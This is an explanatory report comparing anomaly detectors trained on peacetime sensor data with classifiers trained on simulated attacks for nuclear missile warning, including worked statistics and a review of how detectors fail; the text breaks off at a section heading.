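# Anomaly Detection on Peacetime Data and Classifiers Trained on Simulated Attacks in Nuclear Missile Warning

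## What missile-warning sensors record and the two ways to train on it

Missile warning is the military task of detecting missile launches, working out where the missiles will land and telling national leaders in time for them to act. The United States and Russia use infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and large ground radars, which detect the missile itself later in its flight. Software sorts the signals, and people on duty judge whether a report is valid.

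Machine learning could take over some of that sorting. A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer, but no sensor has recorded a large nuclear attack because no country has ever launched one. Engineers have two ways to train a model without such recordings. In anomaly detection, they train it on recordings of ordinary days, which are abundant, and have it flag whatever departs from them. Alternatively, they can simulate attacks on a computer and train a model, called a classifier, to tell the simulated attacks from everything else. Nobody can test either kind of detector on a real attack, so the evidence for or against each is indirect. Some of it comes from missile warning itself, some from other fields where people look for events they have never recorded, and some from calculation.

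### From launch to warning

When an intercontinental ballistic missile leaves its silo, its exhaust soon shows up in images from a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles above the Earth. A satellite at that height circles in step with the planet's rotation, so it always covers the same region, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for the US Congress. The main American system, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), images the whole surface of the Earth every 10 seconds, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

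A missile appears as a bright spot that moves from one image to the next. Software on the ground joins these detections into a track, a series that it treats as one moving object. The track and the plume's brightness together give the missile's type, its speed when the engine burns out, its path and its likely point of impact. Tracks that do not come from missiles or rockets are false tracks, and operators or software dismiss most of them. A false attack warning is much more serious. It is a mistaken report of an attack that reaches warning officers or their superiors as possibly real. In 1983, a malfunction in the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system produced such a report, of incoming American missiles. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as an example of what immature or poorly tested systems can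 do.

In the United States, a possible launch triggers an alert at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how analysts there check that the satellite detection is legitimate, look for corroboration from ground radar and validate the calculated path and target. If they believe the threat, they quickly report it to military and political leaders; otherwise, the report goes no further. The warning officer judges whether a sensor report is valid and passes that judgement on, but has no say over retaliation. The officer has to work fast because leaders have only about 15 minutes to decide in an attack with intercontinental missiles.

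In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, an automated warning goes to the leadership when the system records a launch. The duty operator reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning already sent is likely an error and should go no further. An American analyst, by contrast, holds a message back until it looks sound.

Neither country relies on satellites alone. The United States seeks agreement between two kinds of sensor that work by different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. This independent confirmation is officially called "dual phenomenology". Infrared satellites measure heat, while radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes from solid objects. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a missile plume to a satellite, but it produces no radar echo, and a fault in a radar's computer doesn't create a hot spot in a satellite image. For both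 sensors to report the same missile wrongly, two unrelated things usually have to go wrong at once.

Independent confirmation takes time, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Radar detects hypersonic weapons, which fly low and manoeuvre, even later. Hruby and Miller suggest that for such weapons two different kinds of space sensor might have to confirm each other. They also raise the possibility of sending an alert before confirmation, when satellites have already detected preparations at the launch site, and correcting it if the second sensor disagrees. That would give leaders some extra minutes but produce more alerts that later turn out to be wrong. Agreement between satellite and radar establishes only that a missile is in flight, so a test launch also passes this check.

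Early-warning systems still rely on rule-based AI, which follows rules that people wrote, according to a 2024 background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The software identifies a launch and its trajectory, then sends the result to human operators for validation. In February 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of US Northern Command, told Congress that, to make missile detection faster, people should supervise the machine instead of making each final decision.

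The American missile-warning system is changing. In September 2026, the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, the predecessor of SBIRS (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). *USSF-57*, from the launch tracker Outrocket, lists the first successor to SBIRS for launch in 2027. A separate network in low orbit is under construction, and its launches resumed in July 2026 after delays (Novelly, 2026, *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms*). Space Operations Command announced that a Colorado squadron accepted FORGE, new ground software for processing data, for operational use in September 2025.

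### Why a plume stands out

From orbit, a burning rocket is a small hot object against the sunlit Earth. Geoff Forden, then at MIT, compared the brightness of the two in Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), using the Titan II, an obsolete American missile for which he had brightness data. At a distance of 100 metres, the missile's plume outshines everything around it, because a square metre of sunlit ground reflects fairly little light. But Forden assumed that one satellite pixel covers a square half a kilometre on each side, so the pixel collects the plume's light together with the sunlight reflected from 250,000 square metres of ground.

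American warning satellites have used a narrow infrared band around 2.7 microns since the programme began, because it helps separate rocket plumes from reflected sunlight. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, and the longest visible red is at about 0.7.) Burning rocket fuel produces hot water vapour that radiates strongly in this band, and cool water vapour in the air absorbs in the same band. Sunlight reflected from a low cloud or a snowfield crosses the damp lower atmosphere twice and is weakened both times. Light from a plume crosses it only once, and after the rocket has climbed above most of the vapour, little of the plume's light is absorbed. The vapour also dims the rocket during its first seconds of flight, while it is still low.

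Some of the background survives this filtering. When the sun, the surface and the satellite line up, the Earth reflects sunlight like a mirror, and far more of it than usual reaches a pixel. The tops of very high clouds sit above much of the vapour, so the sunlight they reflect is dimmed less. The sensors also detect real heat sources other than rockets. SBIRS, which works in more than one infrared band, registers fires, explosions and plane crashes, and its predecessor picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. According to CSIS, the US Air Force detected and tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014, or about 22 a day, and had passed 7,000 by August 2015.

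A plume's brightness also changes as the rocket climbs. At low altitude, there is enough oxygen for unburnt fuel to keep burning behind the rocket, and the shock of the exhaust hitting the surrounding air heats it further. Forden puts the peak of these effects at around 20 kilometres. Above that, the oxygen thins out, and the rocket is moving so fast that its exhaust comes out almost at rest relative to the air, which weakens the shock. The plume is therefore dim between roughly 40 and 90 kilometres. Higher still, it brightens again as the thin atmosphere compresses the exhaust and a new shock wave reheats it.

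This rise, dip and recovery helps a detector distinguish a missile from a forest fire, which doesn't follow that pattern. The exact curve depends on the fuel and the flight, so a catalogue of recorded signatures is useful, and the US Air Force's intelligence centre for air and space keeps one. But software that loses the missile during the dip may start a second track when the plume brightens, making one missile look like two.

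### Pixels, tracks and launch patterns

Does the archive of real recordings contain anything that looks like a nuclear attack? The answer depends on the level at which one asks.

At the pixel level, the task is to separate a missile's plume from the background, and real data are plentiful. Every image of the Earth is an example of background, and the images cover every season and sun angle. Some also contain plumes from test launches, space launches and missiles that states have fired in conventional wars. In January 2020, SBIRS detected more than a dozen Iranian missiles fired at US personnel in Iraq. A rocket motor burns the same way whatever payload it carries, so for a missile type with a long history of tests, the archive already contains the plume that a nuclear attack would produce, labeled as a test. Data are lacking for new missiles that have flown only a few times.

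A track classifier has to separate missiles from false missile tracks, which can come from a string of glints, an aircraft or a sensor fault, and real examples of both exist. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Training such a program doesn't require simulated attacks, because real launches leave plenty of other evidence that people can use to label which old tracks were rockets.

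The archive is little help with the launch pattern, meaning the number, origin, direction and timing of launches taken together. It holds single test shots, space launches and conventional barrages like Iran's, but no nuclear attack. The launch pattern is also where an attack differs from a test. A missile fired down a test range and one fired at a city can be the same model with the same motor, leaving the same plume and, for the first minutes, much the same kind of track. One missile rising from a known test site towards an empty patch of ocean is routine, but people would recognize without machine learning that two hundred rising from silo fields within a few minutes is not.

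The difficult cases lie in between, such as a lone missile from a submarine in an unexpected place, or a conventional barrage with missile types that can also carry nuclear warheads. Hruby and Miller think a well-trained AI system could be better and faster than people at telling a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. That may be possible with enough other intelligence, but the plume will not help, because the motor burns the same propellant under either warhead.

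Peacetime data are real recordings from warning sensors with no nuclear attack in them. They include many launches, along with fires, sunlight on clouds and signals from broken sensors, so a model trained on them will not generally treat a launch as an anomaly. Many anomaly detectors would probably still pick out a rocket's plume in a single image, because plumes fill so few of the pixels. Among tracks, however, a rocket on its way to orbit is ordinary. A detector that looks at the pattern of launches can react only to what is unusual about a launch or a group of them, and a small attack that resembles a test may not be unusual enough.

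### The two methods and their errors

An anomaly detector is a model trained only on peacetime data. It scores each new observation by how far the observation departs from those data. An attack classifier is a model trained on both simulated attacks and data that contain no attack. It scores each new observation by how closely the observation resembles the simulated attacks. With either model, a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

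A high score from an anomaly detector means that the observation is unusual. The cause could be an attack, a new kind of space rocket or a failing sensor. A high score from an attack classifier means that the observation resembles what the simulation's builders thought an attack would look like. The classifier's alarm is more specific, but it is more vulnerable to the builders' mistakes.

Whatever the method, each observation ends in one of four ways:

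| | Score above the threshold | Score at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Detection | Missed attack |
| No attack | False alarm | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, or detections divided by the sum of detections and missed attacks. Since the top row of the table is empty for real nuclear attacks, engineers have to fill it with stand-ins, such as simulated attacks or recordings of real test launches. If a system detects 99 per cent of these stand-ins, its detection rate for real attacks could still be different.

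The false-alarm rate, which is how often the detector raises an alarm with no attack under way, comes from the bottom row, where real data exist. It is meaningless without a unit, such as per image or per infrared event. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per million observations, an invented figure. If it scores every SBIRS image, at one every 10 seconds, it makes about 3.2 million observations a year and raises about three false alarms. If a detector with the same rate scores only notable infrared events, at the 2014 count of 8,000 a year, it raises one false alarm in 125 years.

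For a given score, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Reducing both errors requires a score that better separates attacks from everything else. The choice of threshold therefore depends on which error a government fears more, and governments differ. Hruby and Miller point to studies that find concern in China about missing an attack, and a state that worries about losing its weapons in a surprise strike has a motive to set its threshold low.

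### What policy writers propose

Writers on nuclear policy have discussed training data, mostly without distinguishing the levels at which the data exist. Hruby and Miller note that data exist on the signatures of ballistic missile launches, but that engineers may need to add simulated data from physical models of rocket combustion for newer or less tested missiles. An AI system could then compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known launches from the same location to check whether the report is credible. Real recordings are scarce for hypersonic missiles, so simulated data would have to come from design information and accurate models of flight. Hruby and Miller do not think even good simulated data can replace large amounts of real data. They consider erroneous output a significant risk of AI in early warning because training data are sparse and tests are few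 and expensive. A person responsible for catching errors may not notice them, or may not have time to reach an independent answer.

Hruby and Miller, however, propose simulating missile plumes, not whole attacks. Engineers understand the chemistry behind a combustion model and can check the model against each new test flight. A simulated attack can't be checked this way, and its author has to guess how many missiles an adversary would fire, from where and in what order. Hruby and Miller may be right to be confident about adding simulated plumes to real ones, but that confidence does not extend to a classifier that learns whole attacks from a simulator.

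They see a related gap in records of warning-system failures. Such failures are rare, so simulated examples would need careful construction to be complete and accurate. The gap is also a problem for anomaly detection. Peacetime data include only the sensor faults that have already happened, so a new kind of fault will look like a departure from normal, just as an attack would.

Agahi's article assigns different purposes to matching and anomaly detection. Matching works much as in Hruby and Miller's paper, which Agahi draws on: software compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known missile signatures to help establish whether the warning is credible. Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings to find faulty equipment and unreliable data, so an anomaly is a reason to doubt a warning. A detector designed to raise attack alarms would instead treat the same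 anomaly as a reason to issue a warning. A warning officer would need information beyond the anomaly score to decide which interpretation is right.

Others warn that real data are scarce, but they do not all mean the same data. Su and colleagues report common concern over the lack of historical data on nuclear crises, of which there have been few. Chernavskikh makes a similar point about decision-support software, which would help commanders judge a situation and weigh responses. The concern is well founded for such software, but it has little bearing on whether a model can recognise a plume, because there are decades of plume records.

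Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network before a 2023 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, argues that any deep-learning model for nuclear command and warning would have to rely largely on synthetic data. Saltini calls on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks out of these systems until researchers can explain how the networks reach their outputs and have dealt with their other technical limits. "Largely synthetic" overstates how much of the pixel and track data would have to be simulated, but the launch patterns for nuclear attacks in the training set would all be synthetic.

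Saltini's essay opens with an invented scenario set in 2029. An American detection system, trained on synthetic data, has a perfect record of detecting test launches. During a war over Taiwan, it falsely reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles, possibly because a routine submarine drill coincided with strange atmospheric conditions. The operators trust the system's record, and the United States launches a counterattack. The scenario is not evidence about real systems, but real operators could make the same mistake. They needed to know the system's false-alarm rate, which cannot be calculated from correctly detected launches, however many there are.

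## How a detector learns peacetime activity and flags departures

To build an anomaly detector, engineers choose features (the numbers that describe each observation), fit a model to the features of the peacetime data, and use the model to score new observations.

The main families of detector differ in the kind of model they fit. Nearly all the published evidence on how they fail comes from photographs, benchmark tables and industrial sensors. The same mathematics applies to missile warning, but the detectors may score differently there.

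### Choosing features

For a pixel, the features might be its brightness in each infrared band, or in each of the last ten images. For a track, they might be its speed, heading, rate of climb and brightness at set times after launch. For a launch pattern, engineers could count the launches in the past ten minutes and measure the distances between launch sites.

This choice limits what the detector can find. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes observations that are odd in themselves from those that are odd only in context. A daily average temperature below freezing is normal in the Antarctic but would be an anomaly in the Amazon. Similarly, a missile rising from an unfamiliar patch of ocean is a contextual anomaly, and a detector can notice it only if the launch site is among its features. The review also describes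 group anomalies, whose members may each be normal. Two hundred missiles launched together are a group anomaly, but a detector that scores tracks one at a time could give each of them a low anomaly score.

### Distance from the mean

The simplest model consists of the average of each feature and a record of how the features vary together. It scores a new observation by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average:

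$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $\mu$ is the list of their averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. With only one feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several features, a departure of a given size produces a larger $D$ in a direction where normal data vary little.

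Suppose the two features of a track are how long the motor burns and how fast the rocket is moving when it burns out. Longer burns usually mean higher speeds, so let the correlation be 0.9 (an invented figure). A new track has a burn 1.5 standard deviations longer than average and a speed 1.5 standard deviations below average. Neither reading is unusual alone, since about 13 per cent of normal tracks lie at least that far from the average on any one feature. Together they give

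$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25}{0.19} = 45$$

If normal tracks follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, only 1 in 1,000 has a squared distance above 13.8, so the new track raises an alarm at that cut-off. A track at +1.5 on both features would score only 2.4. The new track scores much higher because its two readings differ by 3. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the features has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a difference of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations, and 6.7 squared is 45. Separate limits on burn time and speed would not have flagged this track.

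In hyperspectral imaging, where a camera records each pixel in many narrow wavelength bands, specialists call this calculation the Reed–Xiaoli or RX detector. *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (2026) describes a version that runs on a drone. The software takes 1,000 lines of an image at a time, computes the average and covariance of all their pixels, and scores each pixel against them. It doesn't need labels or an archive. However, the average and covariance include any anomalous pixels, and operators cannot tune the detector to a particular target even if they know what it looks like.

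RX also assumes that the background follows a single Gaussian distribution. *A Photorealistic Dataset and Vision-Based Algorithm for Anomaly Detection During Proximity Operations* (2024), which uses images of a space station in lunar orbit, found that this assumption fits poorly when the light changes. Its method divides each image into a grid of 16 cells with separate statistics and compares the image with a reference. A warning satellite has a similar problem because it views sea, snow and sunlit cloud together, and a single average describes each of them poorly.

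Detection also gets harder as sensors add bands, according to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on estimating covariance matrices. With 100 bands, the covariance matrix has 5,050 separate entries, and the software has to estimate every one from the data. Warning satellites use few bands, which avoids this difficulty but gives RX less information in each pixel.

Extra features can make anomalies harder to detect even when the estimates are good. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the Mahalanobis distance between the internal features of neural networks that recognise photographs to pick out foreign images. They measured the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomaly a higher score than a random normal observation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When they kept only the most informative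 combinations of features, the AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the foreign images to choose those combinations, and the best choice for one set of foreign images made others harder to detect. Engineers without attack recordings cannot choose features this way, although they could guess which to keep from simulations.

### Density

Peacetime data are unlikely to form one cloud. Fires, space launches and glints probably each form their own. Density estimation allows for this by estimating $p(x)$, which measures how thickly normal data are packed around each point. The score is high where the data are sparse:

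$$s(x) = -\log p(x)$$

A mixture model adds up several Gaussians, perhaps one for each kind of event. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training example and adds up the bumps. The method works well with a few features, but Ruff and colleagues point out that the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. With a single Gaussian, the density score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two rank observations in the same order.

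A normalizing flow is a neural network for data with many features. It learns a reversible transformation $f$ that turns the normal data into a simple Gaussian cloud, whose density $p_Z$ is known. The density of the original observation then follows exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

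The same correction exposes a weakness of all density scores. A density is an amount of probability per unit of a feature, so it depends on the scale on which engineers choose to measure the feature. If they switch from kilometres to miles, every density changes by the same factor and the ranking stays as it was. A switch from brightness to the logarithm of brightness stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Take two tracks, again with invented figures:

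| | Brightness | Density per unit of brightness | Density per unit of log brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track A | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Track B | 100 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

Which track is more anomalous depends on the scale. Track B is 25 times as anomalous as track A on the plain scale, but only half as anomalous on the logarithmic scale. Both scales are reasonable, and astronomers routinely use a logarithmic one.

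Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that under mild conditions a reversible change of features can give the data any ranking, even if the density model is perfect. More data or a better network therefore won't fix this. They illustrate it with an image made up almost entirely of near-black pixels and a few white ones. A person would call the white pixels the anomalies, but the density score picks out a particular dark grey. This is because the black pixels are spread over many slightly different shades while the white ones are nearly identical, so the density at white is no lower than at any given shade of black.

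One proposal is to divide the density of normal data by a second density that describes the background or the anomalies. Rescaling the data changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, this method requires an explicit guess about what anomalies look like, which engineers had hoped to avoid by choosing anomaly detection.

Density scores also failed in practice. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow then needed 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model rated the house numbers as more normal than new photographs of animals and vehicles. Two other types of deep model made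 the same error. A Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave the animals and vehicles a lower likelihood.

Later work has explained much of this. The reversal usually occurs when the foreign images are simpler than the normal ones, as a plain digit is simpler than a photograph of a dog. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) relates the reversal to the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a point. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restored the expected order on standard benchmarks by disturbing each input before scoring it, with stronger disturbances for inputs that less resembled stored normal examples. Unmodified models still have the problem, and Li and colleagues found that a modern diffusion model failed as well. The worry for a warning satellite is that such a model might rate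 an unusually simple image, such as a blank frame from a failed detector, as very normal.

Tracks are probably safer than images in this respect. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average AUC of 14 methods, at 0.86, and fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where most of the other methods did too. They attribute the difference from images to tables having fewer features and weaker correlations between them. A track with a dozen features is more like a table row than an image. However, the flow's weaker results came mostly on datasets with strongly correlated features, and physics closely links a rocket's speed, height and burn time.

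### Boundaries around normal data

An alarm only requires knowing whether an observation is inside or outside the normal region, so estimating the density everywhere may be more work than necessary. One-class methods learn the boundary directly. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest sphere, with centre $c$ and radius $R$, that contains most of the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_{R,c}\; R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;\|x_i-c\|^2-R^2\bigr)$$

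The first term keeps the sphere small and the second penalises examples left outside. The engineer sets $\nu$, which is roughly the share of normal examples that the sphere may leave out. A sphere is a crude shape, so in practice a function called a kernel first maps the data into a space where a simple boundary can follow a complicated region. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) separates most of the data from the origin of that space with a flat boundary, placed as far from the origin as possible. Its score is $\rho - \langle w, \phi(x)\rangle$, where $\phi$ is the kernel's mapping and $w$ and $\rho$ fix the direction and position of the boundary. With the usual Gaussian kernel, the one-class SVM gives the same boundary as SVDD.

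The result depends heavily on the kernel, and a boundary that is too loose causes the detector to miss anomalies. Without examples of anomalies, these methods in effect treat an anomaly as equally likely anywhere. On the 47 tabular datasets, the one-class SVM had an average AUC of only 0.66.

Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network $\phi_\omega$ and trains it to bring normal examples as close as possible to a fixed centre:

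$$\min_{\omega}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi_\omega(x_i)-c\|^2$$

The network can reach a perfect result in training by ignoring its input and always returning $c$, but an attack would then have a distance of zero, just like every training example. Engineers can prevent this failure, called collapse, by restricting the network's design, freezing part of a network trained for another task, or adding examples of anomalies. Even without a full collapse, the network may map some unusual inputs to the same place as normal ones, so the detector misses them. Deep SVDD averaged 0.77 on the tabular datasets, about the same as principal component analysis, a linear method with no neural network.

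### Reconstruction and prediction

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Because engineers train it only on normal data, they expect it to rebuild anomalies badly. The score is the squared error of the reconstruction,

$$s(x)=\|x-d(e(x))\|^2$$

where $e$ compresses and $d$ rebuilds.

In the two-feature example, a linear autoencoder that stores one number per track would record the track's position along the line on which burn time and speed rise together. It would rebuild the track at +1.5 and −1.5 as an average track, with a squared error of 4.5, against about 0.1 for a typical normal track, and so raise an alarm. But it would miss a track at +10 on both features. That track lies exactly on the line, so the autoencoder would rebuild it perfectly and score it zero, even though no rocket in the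 archive comes close to it and its squared Mahalanobis distance is 105.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every linear autoencoder of this type has such points, arbitrarily far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes also found similar points in non-linear networks. After training one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, they constructed an image that resembled none of these digits. The network rebuilt it with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. The experiment shows that a network with low errors on normal data can still miss an anomaly, and engineers with no real anomalies to test on can't easily tell which networks will. It doesn't measure how often an accidental anomaly would be missed, because Bouman and Heskes searched for such images deliberately and not every training run produced them.

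For data that arrive in sequence, a model can instead predict the next reading from the last $k$ readings and score the error of the prediction:

$$s_t=\|x_t-\hat{x}_t(x_{t-1},\dots,x_{t-k})\|^2$$

The idea also works for sequences of events, so it could be applied to launch patterns. *A comparative evaluation of novelty detection algorithms for discrete sequences* (Domingues, Michiardi and colleagues, 2019) includes RIPPER, a program that learns rules for which event follows which. When an event breaks a rule, RIPPER raises the anomaly score in proportion to the confidence assigned to that rule.

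Detection based on prediction error can raise false alarms when normal events are unpredictable. The preceding images give no sign that a rocket is about to ignite, so a weather satellite's launcher produces as large an error as a missile when it ignites. The detector can also miss a slow change. If a sensor's readings drift a little at each step, every reading is close to the one before, and the prediction error may never grow large enough to raise an alarm.

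### Rare and dangerous

All these scores measure rarity, which is a poor guide to danger. *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a drone running a version of RX that updates its average and covariance as each line of the image arrives. According to the paper, high pixel scores do not necessarily correspond to physical objects, let alone to a missing person.

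Some researchers distinguish three kinds of unusual observation, as Ruff and colleagues note. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different source, a rare breed of cat is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. In missile warning, the equivalents might be an attack, a test flight that goes badly wrong, and the first launch of a new space rocket. The methods for finding all three are essentially the same, so a detector may give them the same score.

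Probability theory makes the gap precise. How strongly an observation $x$ points to an attack depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{attack})}{p(x\mid\text{peacetime})}$$

and an anomaly detector estimates only the denominator. Suppose a failing sensor produces a certain garbled track once in a million peacetime observations, and just as often during an attack. The track is extremely rare, yet the ratio is 1, so it is no evidence of an attack at all.

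### Mistakes in the archive and test launches

So far the training data have been correct. In a real archive, some labels will be wrong. An engineer who wants to model rocket tracks, for example, may include false tracks that someone once logged as rockets. Ruff and colleagues describe such data as a mixture,

$$P=(1-\eta)\,P^{+}+\eta\,P^{-}$$

where $P^{+}$ is the distribution of normal data, $P^{-}$ that of the intruders and $\eta$ their share. The larger the share, the more the boundary of the normal region shifts to include them.

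Suppose the training data in the worked example includes faulty tracks, half with readings of +1.5 and −1.5 and half with the reverse. If these tracks make up 1 per cent of the data, they widen the normal spread enough to reduce the new track's squared distance from 45 to 31, which still raises an alarm. At 6 per cent, the squared distance is 12.4, below the cut-off of 13.8, and the detector raises no alarm. Autoencoders have the same weakness. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which networks learned to rebuild the anomalies in their training data.

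Engineers can use robust methods that limit the influence of odd examples in the training data. Domingues and colleagues tested 12 detectors on 81 sets of event sequences and deliberately left anomalies in the training data, on average between 3 and 10 per cent depending on the collection. One of the detectors, t-stide, stores the short runs of events that occur in training, except those that occurred only a few times, which may be anomalies. It then counts how many runs in a new sequence are missing from the store. In missile warning, this precaution would cause false alarms, because some genuine activity is also rare. A detector that discarded every pattern seen only twice would raise an alarm at the third launch from a seldom-used site.

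Test launches are legitimate records in the archive, but they also complicate training. If engineers leave them out of the training data, every test looks like a departure from normal and may raise an alarm. Including them teaches the detector to treat a missile in flight as normal, and a single Gaussian fitted to fires, glints and missiles together would be so wide that much else would pass as normal too. A mixture model can give test launches their own cluster, which keeps the rest of the boundary tight, but a missile fired in an attack could fall inside that cluster.

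The detector can avoid this problem by estimating $p(x\mid t)$, how common a track $x$ is in a given context $t$, rather than how common it is overall. The context can include the launch site, the direction of flight and the number of other missiles in the air. A missile that flies from a known test site towards its usual target area then gets a low anomaly score, and the same missile on a new heading gets a high one. This works only as far as the tests differ from an attack. If a country regularly fired salvos in exercises, the detector would in time score salvos as normal.

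### A trial on reactor equipment

The published trial closest in design to this problem concerns cyberattacks on reactor equipment. In December 2025, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois reported on the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), which circulates liquid sodium to reproduce conditions in a type of nuclear reactor without radioactive material. Like missile-warning engineers, they had many real recordings of normal operation but none of an attack.

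Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, used 30 days of data from 214 sensors and control settings. They trained four kinds of detector on normal data, then altered copies of the recordings to imitate attacks in which someone falsifies the readings. They tested each detector on 15 attack scenarios at five levels of severity, which made 300 experiments. (They list 16 scenarios in their table and give the number as 12 in one passage.) In each experiment, they compared the detector's scores for the altered data with its scores for the unaltered data from the same period.

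| Detector | What raises its score | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | An abrupt shift in a sensor's statistics | 0.785 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | A 25-minute run of readings that it rebuilds badly | 0.636 |
| Dependency violation | A break in the usual relationship between two sensors | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | A set of readings across sensors that it rebuilds badly | 0.580 |

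A largely statistical method that detects sudden changes performed best, and the autoencoder did little better than guessing. Performance also varied by type of attack, with an AUC of 0.903 for attacks that broke the physical relationships between sensors. Coordinated attacks on several sites had an AUC of only 0.739, although the paper's summary names them as the easiest to detect. Attacks that slowly made readings less precise and noisier, much as an ageing sensor would, were the hardest to detect, at 0.592. Greater severity often made little difference, and in two scenarios the more severe attacks were harder to detect.

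The ranking may not hold for missile warning. Sudden changes are a good sign of trouble in a steadily running sodium loop, but a warning satellite records one at every ordinary launch. The AUC is also little help in interpreting an alarm when attacks almost never happen. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) criticises test data in which anomalies are far more common than in real life. Domingues and colleagues chose a different measure because false alarms barely affect the AUC when anomalies are rare.

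The scores also depend on the attacks that the Argonne researchers made up, and the four detectors could have ranked differently on other attacks.

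## How a classifier learns from simulated attacks

The Argonne researchers used simulated attacks to test their detectors. The builders of an attack classifier also use simulated attacks to train it, so a poor guess about what an attack looks like affects the classifier itself as well as its test results. But this training also lets the classifier learn how probable an observation would be if an attack were under way, which it cannot learn from peacetime data.

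### Scenarios and simulated recordings

Engineers first write attack scenarios that specify which missiles are launched, from where, at what targets and when. A program then varies the details at random, so that some missiles launch late, some fail and a submarine fires from a different position. This can turn a few dozen scenarios into a million training examples, but every example is still a variation on one of the original scenarios.

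Simulated attacks can easily leave out a plan that an attacker might use. A training set made up of missile salvos, for example, contains nothing like the attacks in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026). *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* examines weapons that enter orbit like a satellite and then brake to fall on a target. In its scenarios, the weapon goes up on an ordinary space rocket, from a launch site and into an orbit that the attacker has already used for satellites. American satellites would detect the launch, but if people took it for a satellite launch, the earliest warning would come when the braking rocket fired. In another version, two rockets leave different sites hours apart, timed so that both weapons pass over their targets at the same moment.

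Another program calculates what the sensors would record in each scenario. It computes each missile's position over time, the brightness of its plume and how much of that light gets through the atmosphere, then converts the result into pixel values with the sensor's blur and noise. The Air Force Institute of Technology's AFIT Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool (ASSET) generates infrared data of this kind, including realistic sensor artefacts. According to *Development and validation of the AFIT scene and sensor emulator for testing* (2017), the tool is meant for work that requires exact knowledge of what was in the scene, which is impractical to get from real sensors. Because the contents of a simulated scene are known, every plume already has a correct label.

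### Adding examples without an attack

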